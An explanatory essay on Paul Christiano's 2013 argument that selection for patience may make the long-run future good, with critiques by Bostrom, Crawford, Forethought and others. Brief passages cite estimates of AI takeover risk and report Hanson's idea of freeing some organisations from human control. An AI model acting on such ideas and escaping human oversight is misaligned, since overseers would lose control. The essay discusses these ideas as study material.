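# Paul Christiano's "Why Might the Future Be Good?"

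## The question Christiano asked and the two answers he compared

*Why might the future be good?* is a short essay that Paul Christiano published on his blog, Rational Altruist, on 27 February 2013. He asks what would make the very distant future worth having, and answers that most of its value will come from people who deliberately try to make the world good. He cross-posted the essay to the forum LessWrong, and it later appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum.

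Christiano was then four years from finishing a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of how machines learn from data. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, which worked on making AI systems do what people intend (Filan, 2021). He now heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded, and advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI.

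### Two stories about a good future

Christiano began with two explanations he kept hearing for why the future might turn out well. In the first explanation, the people who make the decisions have lives that matter morally, and they want good things for themselves. They trade and compromise with one another, which produces a world that is good to live in even if nobody aims at the general good. In the second, some people have altruistic values, meaning preferences about how good the world is for everyone rather than about what happens to themselves. They use whatever influence they have to make the world good.

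Both things can happen in the same world, so the question is which contributes more to a good future. The answer affects what to do today. Someone who thinks the first matters more will want society to keep running smoothly, with effective governments, efficient markets and some control over externalities (costs, such as pollution, that fall on people outside a deal). Someone who thinks the second matters more will care more about what future people value, how much power altruists hold and whether they have the means to carry out their projects. A donor might pay for a better-run patent office on the first view and for the training of future philanthropists on the second. Christiano had noticed that many of his disagreements over particular causes seemed to depend on this question, and that people rarely discussed it except as a contest between political ideologies.

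He sided with the second story, but he ended the essay by giving avoiding disruptions a higher priority than spreading altruism. That June, in *Against moral advocacy* (2013), he argued that changing society's long-term values is unlikely to be a reasonable goal, mainly because success would not be particularly desirable even if it were possible.

A LessWrong reader asked why Christiano looked only at ways the future might be good. Christiano compared his question to asking what drives economic growth. He argued that anyone who wants more growth should find out which forces produce most of it, because a person's power to change an effect may depend on its size. The reader replied that software developers are nearly always too optimistic, and that the most important questions about a project concern what can go wrong. The essay does leave those questions out, since Christiano was looking for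 the main source of value and did not survey the risks.

Christiano restricted the question to the very long run because he wanted to know what conditions most future people will live under, and he expects most of them to live very far from now. The restriction also affects the argument, because over a thousand years a small, steady advantage can outweigh the elections, inheritances and luck that largely determine who has influence over ten years. If one group's influence grows 1 percent a year faster than everyone else's, its relative position improves by a factor of about 2.7 in a century and about 21,000 in a millennium. The question is therefore which kinds of values have such an advantage, even a slight one.

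Christiano thought that, on this timescale, the choice between the stories depends on how much influence altruism will have and how much value altruistic resources create compared with selfish ones. He believed he had something interesting to say about influence, but he described his answer about value as mostly "vague hand-waving".

### The pessimistic picture

Christiano's claims about influence contradicted a view he often heard, that humanity is heading towards cutthroat competition and the loss of empathy unless somebody makes an extraordinary effort to stop it. On that view, people today look mostly self-interested, and evolution seems to have made them so. Perhaps altruism has survived only because humans find it too hard to keep up a convincing pretence of caring. If evolution had more time, and acted on companies and machines less constrained by ordinary morality, it would remove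 the empathy and keep the self-interest and the skill at manipulation.

Christiano observed that people who accept this forecast disagree about how to feel about it. Some call it sad but inevitable, and others call it a catastrophe to prevent. A few welcome it because individuals would be free to bargain and build a world that serves their collective interest. This last group relies on the first of his two stories, which, unlike the second, can hold even if altruism disappears.

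The philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out a detailed version of the worry nine years earlier in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He used two scenarios to argue against what he called the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will go on producing better things because it has already produced minds, language and reason. In one, people copy their minds into computers and can then separate them into parts and trade those parts. Competitive minds start by buying their arithmetic, then their language, then the management of their own lives. Those who insist on doing their own thinking eventually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result is a rich and technologically advanced society that contains nobody whose welfare matters. In the other scenario, minds remain conscious, but constant drudgery is the fittest way of life, and humour, love, art and play die out because they give no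 competitive advantage.

Either scenario could be a disaster without causing extinction. The beings people care about might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of all resources shrinks towards nothing, and Bostrom considered that lost opportunity enough to make the outcome a disaster. He proposed a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, as the remedy because any smaller power that protected its less competitive citizens would fall behind rivals that did not. He did not predict that these scenarios would happen, but he thought the evidence did not justify confidence that they wouldn't.

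Christiano replies that people with good values can compete as hard as anyone now and use what they gain later, so competition need not erode their values. This argument isn't Panglossian either, since nothing in the essay depends on evolution itself leading to more goodness over time, an idea one LessWrong commenter proposed as a third story. Bostrom had considered a similar thought, that free individuals might strike the right balance between investing and enjoying, and gave three reasons to doubt it. The stronger party may steal from the weaker, values may change from one generation to the next, and each person may leave it to others to preserve a way of life that everyone wants preserved. Christiano and Bostrom disagree less than their difference in mood suggests, and much of their disagreement is about whether people's values can stay the same while they compete.

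### Four terms

In this argument, *selection* means any process, biological, economic or political, by which some values gain influence over time at the expense of others. This can happen without anyone dying. Suppose two sisters inherit equal halves of a farm, and one spends her profits on more land while the other spends hers on holidays. Forty years later, most of the valley grows the crops the first sister prefers.

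*Patience* means giving outcomes far in the future nearly as much weight as outcomes now. Economists express it as a low discount rate, the yearly rate at which a person marks down future benefits. At a rate of 2 percent, a dollar's worth of benefit fifty years away is worth about 37 cents today. At 10 percent, it is worth less than one cent. Patient people need not be kind. A ruler who wants statues of himself standing in the year 3000 is as patient as a doctor who wants malaria eradicated by then. This distinction matters a great deal later in the argument.

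*Value drift* is change in what people, organisations or machines value from one generation or copy to the next. Christiano described children, for example, as "very lossy copies" of their parents. He also gave the example of a charitable foundation whose founder wants it to last for generations. The foundation can expand its influence only by hiring, but each new employee brings outside opinions, so its values slowly move back towards those of the people available to hire.

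A *consequentialist system* is a person, organisation or machine that chooses actions by reasoning back from the outcome it wants. A traveller with a nine o'clock flight who works out that the alarm must ring at five reasons this way. A squirrel burying nuts probably doesn't; it has an urge to bury them, which happens to leave it with food in winter. (The term does not refer to consequentialism, the moral theory.) The difference matters because an animal spreads only if it has urges that lead to spreading, so selection acts on what the animal wants. A consequentialist system can spread because spreading is useful for almost any goal, so selection has much less effect on its goals. Christiano thought existing organisations were closer to the squirrel. Those that value growth for its own sake expand aggressively, while the others find it hard to grow as a means to something else without compromising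 what they stand for.

Christiano offered value drift and short-sighted motives as two explanations for why history looks so much more selfish than his theory would suggest. He regarded both as limits of the creatures that have evolved so far, and machine intelligence might remove them.

### The argument in outline

With these terms in hand, the essay reduces to four steps.

1. Selection favours patience. Those who care most about the distant future do most to shape it, so their preferences eventually crowd out preferences about what happens to oneself in the near term.
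2. Humanity's long-term preferences are mostly decent. Once near-term wants drop out, what people want for the future is fairly close to what Christiano wants for it.
3. Deliberate altruism creates most of the value. Resources that people use to make the world good do many times more good than resources they use for themselves.
4. So the future is probably good.

Readers have partly inferred the last step. Christiano wrote that his median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present, and that explicit effort to make a world good is most of what makes it good. He put no probability on the future as a whole being good, and the title includes the word "might". Crawford's (2024) critique, *Should we expect the future to be good?*, nevertheless treats the essay as an argument that the future will be good and rebuilds it from three premises. The first two match steps 1 and 2.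 The third is that if people who care about the long term have disproportionate influence and share Christiano's values, the future will be good by his standards.

Christiano mostly contrasts altruists with egoists, while Crawford contrasts "longtermists", who care most strongly about the future, with "shorttermists", who do not. Crawford remarks, correctly, that the original terms would make the first premise far less plausible. But a process that rewards patience rewards the ruler with his statues as well as the doctor, so step 1 alone is not enough for a good future, and step 2 has to establish that patient people mostly want decent things.

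Step 3, which has no counterpart among Crawford's premises, reduces the share of influence that altruists need without changing the share they have. Even if selection turned out weaker than Christiano supposed, or long-term preferences worse, a small altruistic minority could still account for most of the good in the world. The choice between his two stories also depends on step 3, since most of the value in a world full of patient people might still come from ordinary bargaining. This is awkward because he described step 3 as hand-waving. The argument also assumes that present values survive the arrival of machine intelligence, a gap that LessWrong readers soon pointed out.

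### Whose values, and which machines

Christiano wrote that if humans ever build properly consequentialist systems, we should not expect natural selection to discriminate on the basis of those systems' values. Selection would then not correct bad values, and whatever values the systems start with could last, so the claim does not imply that an AI with any values at all would turn out well. This is why the essay turns next to the values humanity is starting with. Christiano also described futures he would regard as failures, including one in which nearly all resources support automation that experiences nothing, and another full of minds that crave survival but feel no joy.

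His recent statements make an optimistic reading even harder to support. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. He estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Two months later, in the interview *Paul Christiano*, he told Patel (2026) that the risk of an AI takeover within a year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. He does not retract the essay in these statements. It concerned the values that win out over thousands of years and did not address the transition to machine intelligence.

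Christiano judged how good a future would be by his own values, and said so repeatedly. Those values are roughly aggregative, meaning he adds up the good in different lives, so a world with twice as many happy people is twice as good. Someone who cares about average happiness would see no gain in the doubling, and might rank his futures quite differently. Christiano thought a similar analysis would hold for other aggregative values, but might fail for people who believe that being productive makes someone morally valuable. For them, competition already produces the right kind of person, so deliberate altruism has much less to add. He knew several people who thought this way and found their ethics hard to sympathise with.

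## Why selection might favour patience over selfishness

Suppose one woman wants to fill the universe with happy people, and her neighbour wants to fill it with copies of himself. Christiano thought she would gather resources as he does, or join with others to stop him, and use her share to make happy people later. She would foresee that if she began by making people happy, she would leave the universe to his descendants. Both of them therefore have reason to survive, get richer and defend themselves. In the pessimistic picture, he wins because he puts everything into expansion while she gives her resources away.

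This is why Christiano expected selection among consequentialist systems not to depend on their final values, meaning the things they want for their own sake. Systems that behave alike while they compete should do equally well, whatever they plan to do with the resources they gain. The argument resembles Christiano's later strategy-stealing assumption. A hard case for it is a rival that wants only to expand, such as Carl Shulman's "locusts". The argument also applies only to those who care about the future, since someone who wants just a comfortable retirement has no reason to build up resources for the year 3000.

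### Short plans and lossy copies

History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano acknowledged that the mismatch needs explaining. His first explanation was that animals, including humans, mostly act like the squirrel burying its nuts. Their large-scale goals emerge from many drives and habits that each work over short distances and times, so selection has had to act on the drives themselves.

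The second explanation was value drift. A parent who plans well would want descendants who share her values, even if she values freedom or diversity, since her grandchildren will preserve these only if they value them too. Lossy copying from one generation to the next prevents this and also makes the first problem worse. Someone who learns to plan over centuries can't reliably pass on the plan or the inclination to make one, and selection can act only on traits that are passed on reliably.

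A machine might not have either limit. It could choose its actions by working back from a distant goal, and either it or its makers could set its successors' values directly. Christiano thought this control over the next generation was perhaps the most fundamental change that machine intelligence would bring.

A LessWrong reader asked why such machines should be able to outcompete short-sighted rivals, or even survive alongside them. Christiano replied that a competitor unable to reason about the future looks weak in the long run, and could win only by doing something irreversible, such as killing everyone else. This is a large exception because a short-sighted competitor would need to do it only once. The reader objected that many AI researchers seemed to prefer "heuristic soup" designs, and that any value-stable planner humans could build in time might be too inefficient to survive the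 competition.

### What selection does reward

Christiano argued that selection favours people who care more about the future, though what they want from it may make no difference. Each generation shapes the next, and the people who care most about the future will put the most effort into shaping it. For example, patient investors end up with much of the wealth. People who care about the future may also have more children as a way to influence it. Those who care what government will look like in a hundred years will use their political influence to shape it, rather than to win current disputes.

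Some of the examples are stronger than others. The example about children works only if children take after their parents, and Christiano has just said that they do so poorly. In the government example, a party that gives up this year's election to protect the constitution may then watch the winners rewrite it. Crawford also raises the doubt that people who care about the future may hesitate to act on that concern.

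Christiano concluded from these examples that, if selection works efficiently, the most influential people a thousand years from now will be those who cared today about what happens then. Preferences about what happens to oneself would eventually die off. He added that this applies only to a narrow idea of personal identity. Ordinary selfish preferences lose out because they stop at death. A person who expected to live for ten thousand years, or who regarded every copy of himself as himself, could be completely selfish and still as patient as anyone, so selection for patience would not select against him.

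### Two investors

Finance is the clearest case because the arithmetic is simple. Suppose two investors earn the same return, and each year they spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate, which is the best plan for someone who gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of spending. If the impatient investor spends 3 percent a year and the patient investor spends 1 percent, the patient investor's wealth grows 2 percentage points a year faster, whatever the return. The ratio of the patient investor's wealth to the impatient investor's therefore grows as e^(0.02t), where t is in years.

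If the patient investor starts with 1 percent of their combined wealth, she has only about 7 percent after a century, but half after about 230 years and 99 percent after 460. A smaller difference in patience gives the same result more slowly. If the gap were a tenth of a percentage point, she would take about 4,600 years to reach half.

This assumes that nobody steals or confiscates the larger fortune and that her heirs share her values. Over thirty years, the ratio of the patient investor's fortune to the other's rises by a factor of about 1.8, so an heir who squanders 45 percent of it wipes out that gain. A flat tax on all wealth would slow the growth of both fortunes equally and leave the ratio unchanged, but a tax that fell more heavily on savers, taking an extra 2 percent a year from the patient investor, would stop her from ever catching up.

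Blume and Easley (2006) proved a more general version in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*. They studied economies with complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible future event, and showed that whether a consumer survives in the long run depends entirely on discount factors and beliefs. Among equally patient consumers, the market favours those who learn well from evidence. Consumers' other tastes, including their attitude to risk, make no difference, which is close to Christiano's claim that selection ignores final values. But they also showed that when markets are incomplete, as real ones are, this result can fail and those tastes can affect who survives.

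Overtaking other investors is also different from controlling society, since most people live on wages. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel explain that while capital needs workers, each extra machine soon adds little. By adding capital, a rich saver then lowers other owners' incomes by more than she raises her own, and she also raises wages. Once capital can replace labour, this limit no longer applies, and income from capital can outstrip wages indefinitely. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to leave the descendants of the "most patient and sophisticated" of today's AI investors in control of the galaxies.

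### The factor of two

If selection rewards patience, billions of years of evolution should have produced very patient animals. In *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the anthropologist Alan Rogers worked out how patient it should have made humans. He assumed that human preferences have reached an equilibrium, so that no mutation affecting them could spread, and calculated the interest rate at which people with those preferences would be willing to lend and borrow.

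Consider a mother who can give up something now to benefit her daughter one generation later, when the daughter reaches the age the mother is today. A rare gene that inclines her to do this has only a one in two chance of being in the daughter. The gene therefore breaks even only if the daughter gains twice what the mother loses. Over a generation of T years, the return on the investment has to be a factor of two, which gives

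interest rate = (ln 2) / T + rate of population growth.

Rogers took T from Taiwan in 1906, where it was 28.9 years, and assumed that population growth was close to zero for most of human history. This gives a rate of about 2.4 percent a year, which he considered a reasonable match for observed long-term rates. He also predicted that young adults would be the least patient. With birth rates like those of nineteenth-century Utah and a life expectancy of about 45 years, a 20-year-old woman should value a benefit she will receive at 40 at about half its size.

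So biological selection need not push discounting towards zero. Even at a rate of 2.4 percent a year, a benefit a thousand years away counts for about one part in 26 billion of what it would count for today. The factor of two measures the lossy copying that Christiano had already blamed, so this result doesn't refute him. If offspring were genetically identical to their parents, the 2 in the formula would become a 1, and the first term would vanish because ln 1 is zero.

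Population growth would still be a reason to discount the future, however. If a population doubles every ten years, one descendant today is worth two in a decade, so the formula gives a discount rate of about 7 percent a year even with perfect copying. A fast-growing population of identical machines might look impatient because each machine could do so much with resources today.

Sixteen years before Christiano's essay, the economist Robin Hanson suggested that faithful copying might favour patience. In *Evolved Preferences*, an email to a discussion list, Hanson (1997) cited earlier work by Blume and Easley in which asexual reproduction selects for investors who discount the future as little as possible. He argued that those with longer horizons should win out as people found ways to pass on information other than through sex. He predicted "a future of very patient risk-averse asexual Bayesians"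 instead of the impatient young men who dominate science fiction.

Later work casts doubt on the idea that sexual reproduction makes people impatient. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, start from the simpler result that evolved creatures should discount at their death rate plus the rate of population growth. Death rates among hunter-gatherers run from about 1 percent a year at age 10 to 4 percent at 60, which seems too low to explhow impatient people are in experiments. Rogers's factor of two might have explained the difference, but Robson and colleagues point out that his argument implies different discount rates for different mothers. A mother who has a child at 25 waits 25 years for the child to reach her age, while one who has a child at 30 waits 30 years, so the same factor of two implies a lower yearly rate for the second.

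In their own model, parents divide resources between their own survival and that of their newborns. Sex halves the genetic value of a newborn to each parent, so parents keep more for themselves. The halving does not itself make parents less patient, because it applies equally to children born this year and next. But it makes them more patient indirectly, since parents who keep more for themselves are more likely to be alive next year and so have more reason to wait. With population growth held at zero, sex lowers parents' pure rate of time preference, the part of discounting that comes from delay alone, and it may lower their overall discounting as well.

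The model is a counterexample to the general claim that sex makes creatures impatient. It doesn't show that sex made humans patient, or how much impatience faithful copying would remove. Mortality causes discounting in both the sexual and the asexual versions, so a species that stopped recombining its genes would still discount the future if its members continued to die.

### Seven centuries of interest rates

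There is also some evidence that patience has increased in recorded history. In *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, a University of Glasgow working paper, Stefanski and Trew (2023) tried to explain why real interest rates fell from 11 or 12 percent in the fourteenth century to 2 or 3 percent today. In standard theory, the rate depends on economic growth and on how patient people are. Growth was close to zero until about 1800 and then rose, which should have pushed interest rates up. Longer lives could lower rates by giving people more reason to save, but lifespans only began to rise in the nineteenth century, so the remaining explanation is that people became more patient.

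Their explanation requires patience to vary between people, to run in families and to be associated with having more children. They cite earlier studies for the first two. For the third, they found in German survey data that people who call themselves patient have more children, even after allowing for age and income. They also built a model with 10,000 family lines, each with its own level of patience, which children inherit exactly. In the model, parents treat children partly as a way of saving, so patient families have more of them. It starts in 1300 and runs in 25-year steps.

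Impatient family lines quickly become a smaller share of the model's population. In 1300, about 90 percent of the population belongs to the least patient group, whose members discount the future by at least 9 percent a year. By 1600, the second least patient group has replaced it as the largest. The model's interest rate falls by nine percentage points by 2000, compared with nearly eleven in the data. A version with a single family line, and therefore no selection, produces a fall of less than two points.

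When Stefanski and Trew added economic growth, the predicted fall shrank to a little over six points. Across their models, selection accounts for 59 to 69 percent of the average decline, and for about all of it if one compares only the first and last dates. In the published version (2024), they conclude that "selection alone is the key" to the decline, a stronger claim than the 59 to 69 percent supports.

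Nobody measured patience in 1300, so Stefanski and Trew estimated it by taking the spread of patience found in modern surveys and experiments and running their model backwards. Their estimate for the medieval population therefore depends on their theory. As an independent check, they use English wills from 1585 to 1638, which show that richer men left more surviving children, roughly as the model predicts for all but the largest estates. But the wills would look much the same if wealth, rather than patience, had kept children alive.

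Of the model's assumptions, exact inheritance bears most directly on Christiano's argument. In an earlier draft, Stefanski and Trew (2020) let 1 percent of a typical family line change to a different level of patience. Those who became less patient soon dwindled, while those who jumped to the highest level took over the population in under a thousand years instead of several thousand. Random copying errors might therefore speed up selection. Christiano's example of the foundation involves a different kind of error, which pulls every generation back towards the average. Stefanski and Trew think this pull would have to be very strong to cancel the effect of selection, but they leave a full analysis to future work.

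Even the family lines that win out in the model are only moderately patient. The most patient line the model allows discounts the future at about 2.2 percent a year, close to Rogers's figure, and its members care about how many descendants they have and how much those descendants consume. If the model is right, selection has made people better at saving for their families, but Christiano's argument requires people who care what society looks like in a thousand years.

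### Why long views are still rare

After Christiano's essay, Hanson returned to the subject in *Long Views Are Coming*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He describes history as a fierce competition between organisms, genes and cultures to control the distant future, yet almost all the behaviour it has produced is short-term. Foragers planned little further ahead than a hunt, farmers learned to plan for a year, and modern organisations can manage modest plans over a few years. Hanson argues that if competition goes on for long enough, it should produce actors that care about the distant future and can plan for it, and that these should come to dominate. He calls the date when this happens "Long View Day" and wants to bring it closer.

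Hanson's evidence that it hasn't come yet is that few organisations seem to use investment returns to buy future influence. In the preceding post, *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, he notes that investments have long returned more than the rate of economic growth, so a nation, religion or family firm with a long view could buy that influence cheaply. He considers three explanations. Genes may still control culture and impose their factor of two. People may be so bad at long-term plans that cultures have learned not to trust them with large reserves. Or, as he leans towards thinking, cultures may learn slowly and have so far found ways to invest in the long run only in a few areas, such as winning converts. A reader objected to the factor of two, arguing that people give to their children instead of their future selves mainly because those future selves will be old.

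Hanson suspects that poor accountability is a large part of the problem. A manager's career can be wrecked if a five-year plan fails, but someone running a fifty-year plan can have a long, comfortable career and retire before it fails. Hanson suggests using prediction markets, where people bet on future events, to reward good long-term forecasts. Faithful copying would fix the problem Christiano describes by keeping an organisation's goals the same for centuries, but its managers would still need a way to find out whether their plans were any good.

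Better planning would still leave humans in charge, and Hanson thinks humans consistently act on short-term views. If no culture can change that, he suggests releasing some organisations from tight human control and letting selection favour the ones that plan best. Hanson is hesitant about creating powerful entities whose preferences differ from those of living people. But he fears that if ordinary humans discount the future, it will stay neglected without such entities.

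## Whose long-term values would win, and how much good they would do

Selection for patience doesn't determine what patient people want, so Christiano asked what humanity's preferences look like apart from near-term wants. He expected that if people with different long-term preferences bargained successfully, the result would be only modestly worse than a world run on his own values, "perhaps a factor of 10, probably not a factor of 1000". By his way of adding up value, a loss of a factor of 10 is like having one happy person where there could have been ten.

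### Why only a factor of ten

Christiano based this estimate on how people talk about the distant future. They seem to switch to reasoning that produces judgements others would praise, even when nobody will hold them to account. He granted that one could call this a bias, but said his own altruistic values come from a similar process. He also thought most people endorse the preferences they would have after careful thought and dislike attempts to lock in hasty values. He usually sympathised with the hopes other people described for the future, even when those hopes differed from his.

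Christiano worries less than one might expect about loyalty to a nation or a family. A patriot who wants Norwegians to flourish for ever wants nearly what Christiano wants, since he values a flourishing Norwegian as much as any other flourishing person. Such patriots and family loyalists also tend to care about fairness, and few of them want a large share of civilisation's resources for themselves. Their concern seems to widen as they meet their basic needs and think for longer.

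The estimate depends partly on Christiano's attitude to his own values. He is happier to keep values he has because he is human than those that come from his childhood, and he would least like to keep any that depend on his current blood sugar. The values he would keep are more likely to be common to everyone. He also feels some obligation to support his peers' values. Someone more attached to the particulars of their own morality would arrive at a larger factor.

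The evidence for all this is thin. In *Why might the future be good?* Christiano called it an empirical question that he was not well equipped to answer, and said he was drawing mostly on academics and intellectuals. He recognized that they might be unrepresentative even in their forward-looking values. Few of them, for example, probably want their religion to rule forever.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, gives reasons to doubt several of these observations. People today agree about health, wealth and freedom partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. They might stop agreeing once technology lets them pursue their final aims directly, because a life designed for the most intense pleasure may look nothing like one designed to satisfy as many preferences as possible. People also have practical reasons to conform. The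 Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Their disapproval may be sincere, but it doesn't show that they would have reached the same view by reflection alone.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that most people want to follow their more reflective selves. You might suspect that after countless years of moral thought you could no longer justify favouring your partner over a stranger, but you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. The views of people who do reflect may also diverge. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a shorter summary of the essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) compare such people to two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after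 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

Their main argument against convergence is meant to apply whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them have little desire to act on them. Without them, nothing would lead people with different starting points to the same view. Even two utilitarians, who both want as much happiness as possible, could disagree about which experiences are best and which kinds of mind produce them most efficiently.

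Forethought sets a higher standard than Christiano did. It asks whether the future will capture most of the value it could have, so a world that achieved a tenth of that value would count as a failure. But the disagreement is about more than standards if some uses of resources are vastly better than others, as Forethought believes. Christiano's point about the patriot works because being Norwegian has no effect on how much happiness a person gets from a given amount of energy. Most people's loyalty to minds like their own could lead to a much larger loss of value. If some unfamiliar kind of mind could be a thousand times happier on the same energy, a future full of contented, well-meaning humans would achieve only a thousandth of the value it could have.

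### What one percent would have to achieve

Christiano then asked how much altruists would contribute if they remained a minority. He suspected that they would create most of the value, by his standards, even if they controlled only 1 percent of the resources. The claim is easy to express in numbers. Let *k* be the amount of value that altruists create with a unit of resources, divided by the amount that everyone else creates with one. If altruists hold 1 percent, their share of all the value is

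0.01*k* / (0.01*k* + 0.99).

This passes one half only when *k* is greater than 99.

| *k* | Altruists' share of value if they hold 1% of resources | If they hold 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 53% |
| 99 | 50% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99% |

Christiano showed that *k* is at least 1, because altruists who found that selfish people were doing more good could copy them. Showing that *k* is higher than 1 takes a further argument, and he offered two.

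One is population, because self-interested people may build a pleasant world for themselves but have little reason to create as many new people as they could or to use resources efficiently for later generations. This effect can be large on a view that values additional happy lives. Forethought gives the example that the United States would now have more than a billion people if American women had never averaged fewer than four children. That is only about three times its actual population, so ordinary choices about family size don't bring *k* anywhere near 99. A gap that large is easier to imagine between people who are content with one solar system and people who want to fill thousands of galaxies with happy lives.

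His other argument concerns whether future minds are happy at all. Self-interest gives a population no reason to change what its members are like, so the joyless minds in one of his failed futures would stay joyless. Somebody has to aim at happiness unless productive minds happen to be happy, and Christiano thought it implausible that this would be a law of nature. If nobody aims at happiness, *k* could be enormous, because the resources that other people control would produce almost nothing of value.

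Moorhouse and MacAskill reach a similar conclusion when they ask whether self-interest alone could produce a nearly ideal future. They think it might if everybody would recognise and want the best experiences once they had them. But those experiences may be possible only for minds so different from ours that nobody alive could have them and remain the same person. Self-interested people might also create digital servants whose lives are bad.

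The 1 percent claim is hard to reconcile with the factor of 10. Suppose altruists with Christiano's values hold 1 percent of resources and everyone spends their share separately. The altruists then produce 1 percent of the value he could get by directing all resources. If the whole world achieves 10 percent of that value, as the factor of 10 implies, the other 99 percent of resources must produce nine tenths of what is achieved. Altruists would need to hold 5 percent of resources to produce half of it. The two claims therefore fit different assumptions about what everyone else values. If selection has removed short-sighted selfishness and left people with decent long-term aims, altruists are helpful but not essential. They become essential if most people remain selfish or care about things that have almost nothing to do with anyone's welfare.

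The formula also assumes that nobody does harm. Jacy Reese Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, notes that Christiano did not mention the possibility of a future worse than nothing. If altruists controlled 1% of resources, and everyone else did 1/99 as much harm per unit of resources as altruists did good, the total value would be zero. People can also do harm without intending to. Anthis regards the suffering of farmed and wild animals as the largest source of disvalue today, and few people who buy chicken want chickens to suffer.

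### When fanatics are patient too

The most direct attack on the claim that patient people mostly want decent things comes from Crawford. He disputes all three premises of the argument as he rebuilt it. He calls people who care about the future and roughly share Christiano's values "aligned longtermists", and he uses a standard equation from evolutionary game theory, the replicator equation, to work out how their share of the population would change:

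d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ (*f*ᵢ − *f̄*).

Here *x*ᵢ is the share of the population in group *i*, *f*ᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and *f̄* is the average rate for the population. A group that spreads faster than average gains share, and one that spreads more slowly loses it. A group can spread by having children or winning converts, and a time step can be any length.

Crawford starts with a case that favours Christiano. The population contains only aligned longtermists, who make up 1 percent, and "shorttermists", who don't care about the distant future. If the longtermists always spread faster, they end up as nearly the whole population. Crawford calculates that with a growth advantage of 0.1 they reach 5 percent after 7 time steps, but his equation gives about 16.5 steps, and after 7 they make up only 2 percent. This mistake affects the timing but not the eventual result. With an advantage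 of 0.5, he correctly calculates that they pass 10 percent within 5 steps and reach 60 percent after 10.

His proof that the longtermists must win has a more interesting gap. He assumes only that they always spread faster, but this isn't enough if their advantage fades. If it starts at 0.1 and halves every ten steps, for example, they always spread faster but never exceed about 4 percent of the population. This could happen if altruistic ideas spread quickly among the people most open to them, then slowed once most of those people had adopted them.

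Crawford then adds fanatics, who care intensely about the future and want something Christiano would find terrible. His examples include Nazis, Maoists and religious extremists. The aligned longtermists again start at 1 percent of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, while one group of fanatics starts at 0.2 percent and spreads at 1.8. Everyone else spreads at a rate of 1. At first both groups grow at the expense of the shorttermists. The aligned longtermists peak at just over 20 percent after about 8.4 steps, when the fanatics already make up half the population. After that the average rate is higher than 1.5, so the longtermists' share falls. By step 20 they are back to about 1 percent and the fanatics make up nearly all the rest.

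Crawford chose these rates by hand, and he concedes that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. He finds it equally implausible that aligned longtermists would always spread faster than every fanatical group. In an appendix, he gives a case in which the longtermists win even though some fanatical group is growing faster than they are at every step. The longtermists start at 5 percent and spread steadily at a rate of 1.5. The other 95 percent belongs to fanatical groups that take turns spreading at 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. Nazism provides some historical support for this pattern, since it spread very fast and then lost power within twelve years by starting a war it could not win.

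Crawford considers several replies that Christiano might make. One is that impartial concern for others may have a natural appeal that fanaticism lacks. Crawford answers that this is true in peaceful and prosperous times, but fear and insecurity help movements that offer a simple creed and a strong sense of belonging. Aligned longtermists may also be closer to the technological frontier, but Crawford responds that fanatics can learn to use the same tools and will hesitate less before using them. Even if fanatics became numerous, longtermists might have more influence per person because they reason better and are more willing to cooperate. Crawford counters that a small group can seize power by force and silence those who disagree.

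I think the reply about cooperation is too important to leave unresolved, since Christiano's estimate explicitly depends on successful bargaining. A group that others can't trust has fewer allies and more enemies, which should slow its growth in the long run. But this helps only if the others remain strong enough to resist, and a fanatical group that takes permanent control needs to succeed only once. Christiano's remarks about the patriot don't cover this case either, because they are about people who want good things for too few others, while a Nazi also wants terrible things for everyone else.

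Crawford's other two objections apply even without fanatics. Aligned longtermists know how much is at stake and how uncertain they are about facts and values, so they may avoid drastic action. People with short-term aims can be bolder and still change the distant future by accident. His example is Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement. These objections weaken the link between caring about the future and shaping it. But accidental effects don't push in any consistent direction, and Christiano's argument concerns small advantages that accumulate over centuries.

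Finally, Crawford argues that aligned longtermists could fail even if they alone controlled the future. They might build an AI that doesn't share their values, or one that shares values they would later reject, or they might end up at war with aliens. He concludes that there is no principled way to put a precise probability on the future being good. His model alone doesn't establish that, because it shows only that the outcome depends on growth rates nobody knows. It does show how much Christiano's optimism depends on the absence of a faster-growing patient group with bad aims.

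### Trade between people who disagree

Even if neither convergence nor selection leads people to good values, they might still reach a good future by bargaining. Christiano assumed successful bargaining when he made his estimate, and Forethought considers it the most likely route to a future that achieves most of its potential. Bargaining is simplest when groups want different things. For example, environmentalists could keep the Earth wild while utilitarians filled distant galaxies with happy people, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Very capable AI could help by finding such deals and enforcing them.

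The gains are much smaller when every group wants as many resources as possible and values the last galaxy as much as the first. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worshippers of different gods have little to offer each other, even if they look similar to outsiders. This is a problem for Christiano's argument because selection for patience may favour people with these open-ended aims. Forethought cites his essay for the idea that altruists may come to dominate by saving more and having more children. It replies that people who don't discount the future could just as well be self-interested or devoted to a misguided ideology, and that the most important decisions may come too early for slow selection to matter.

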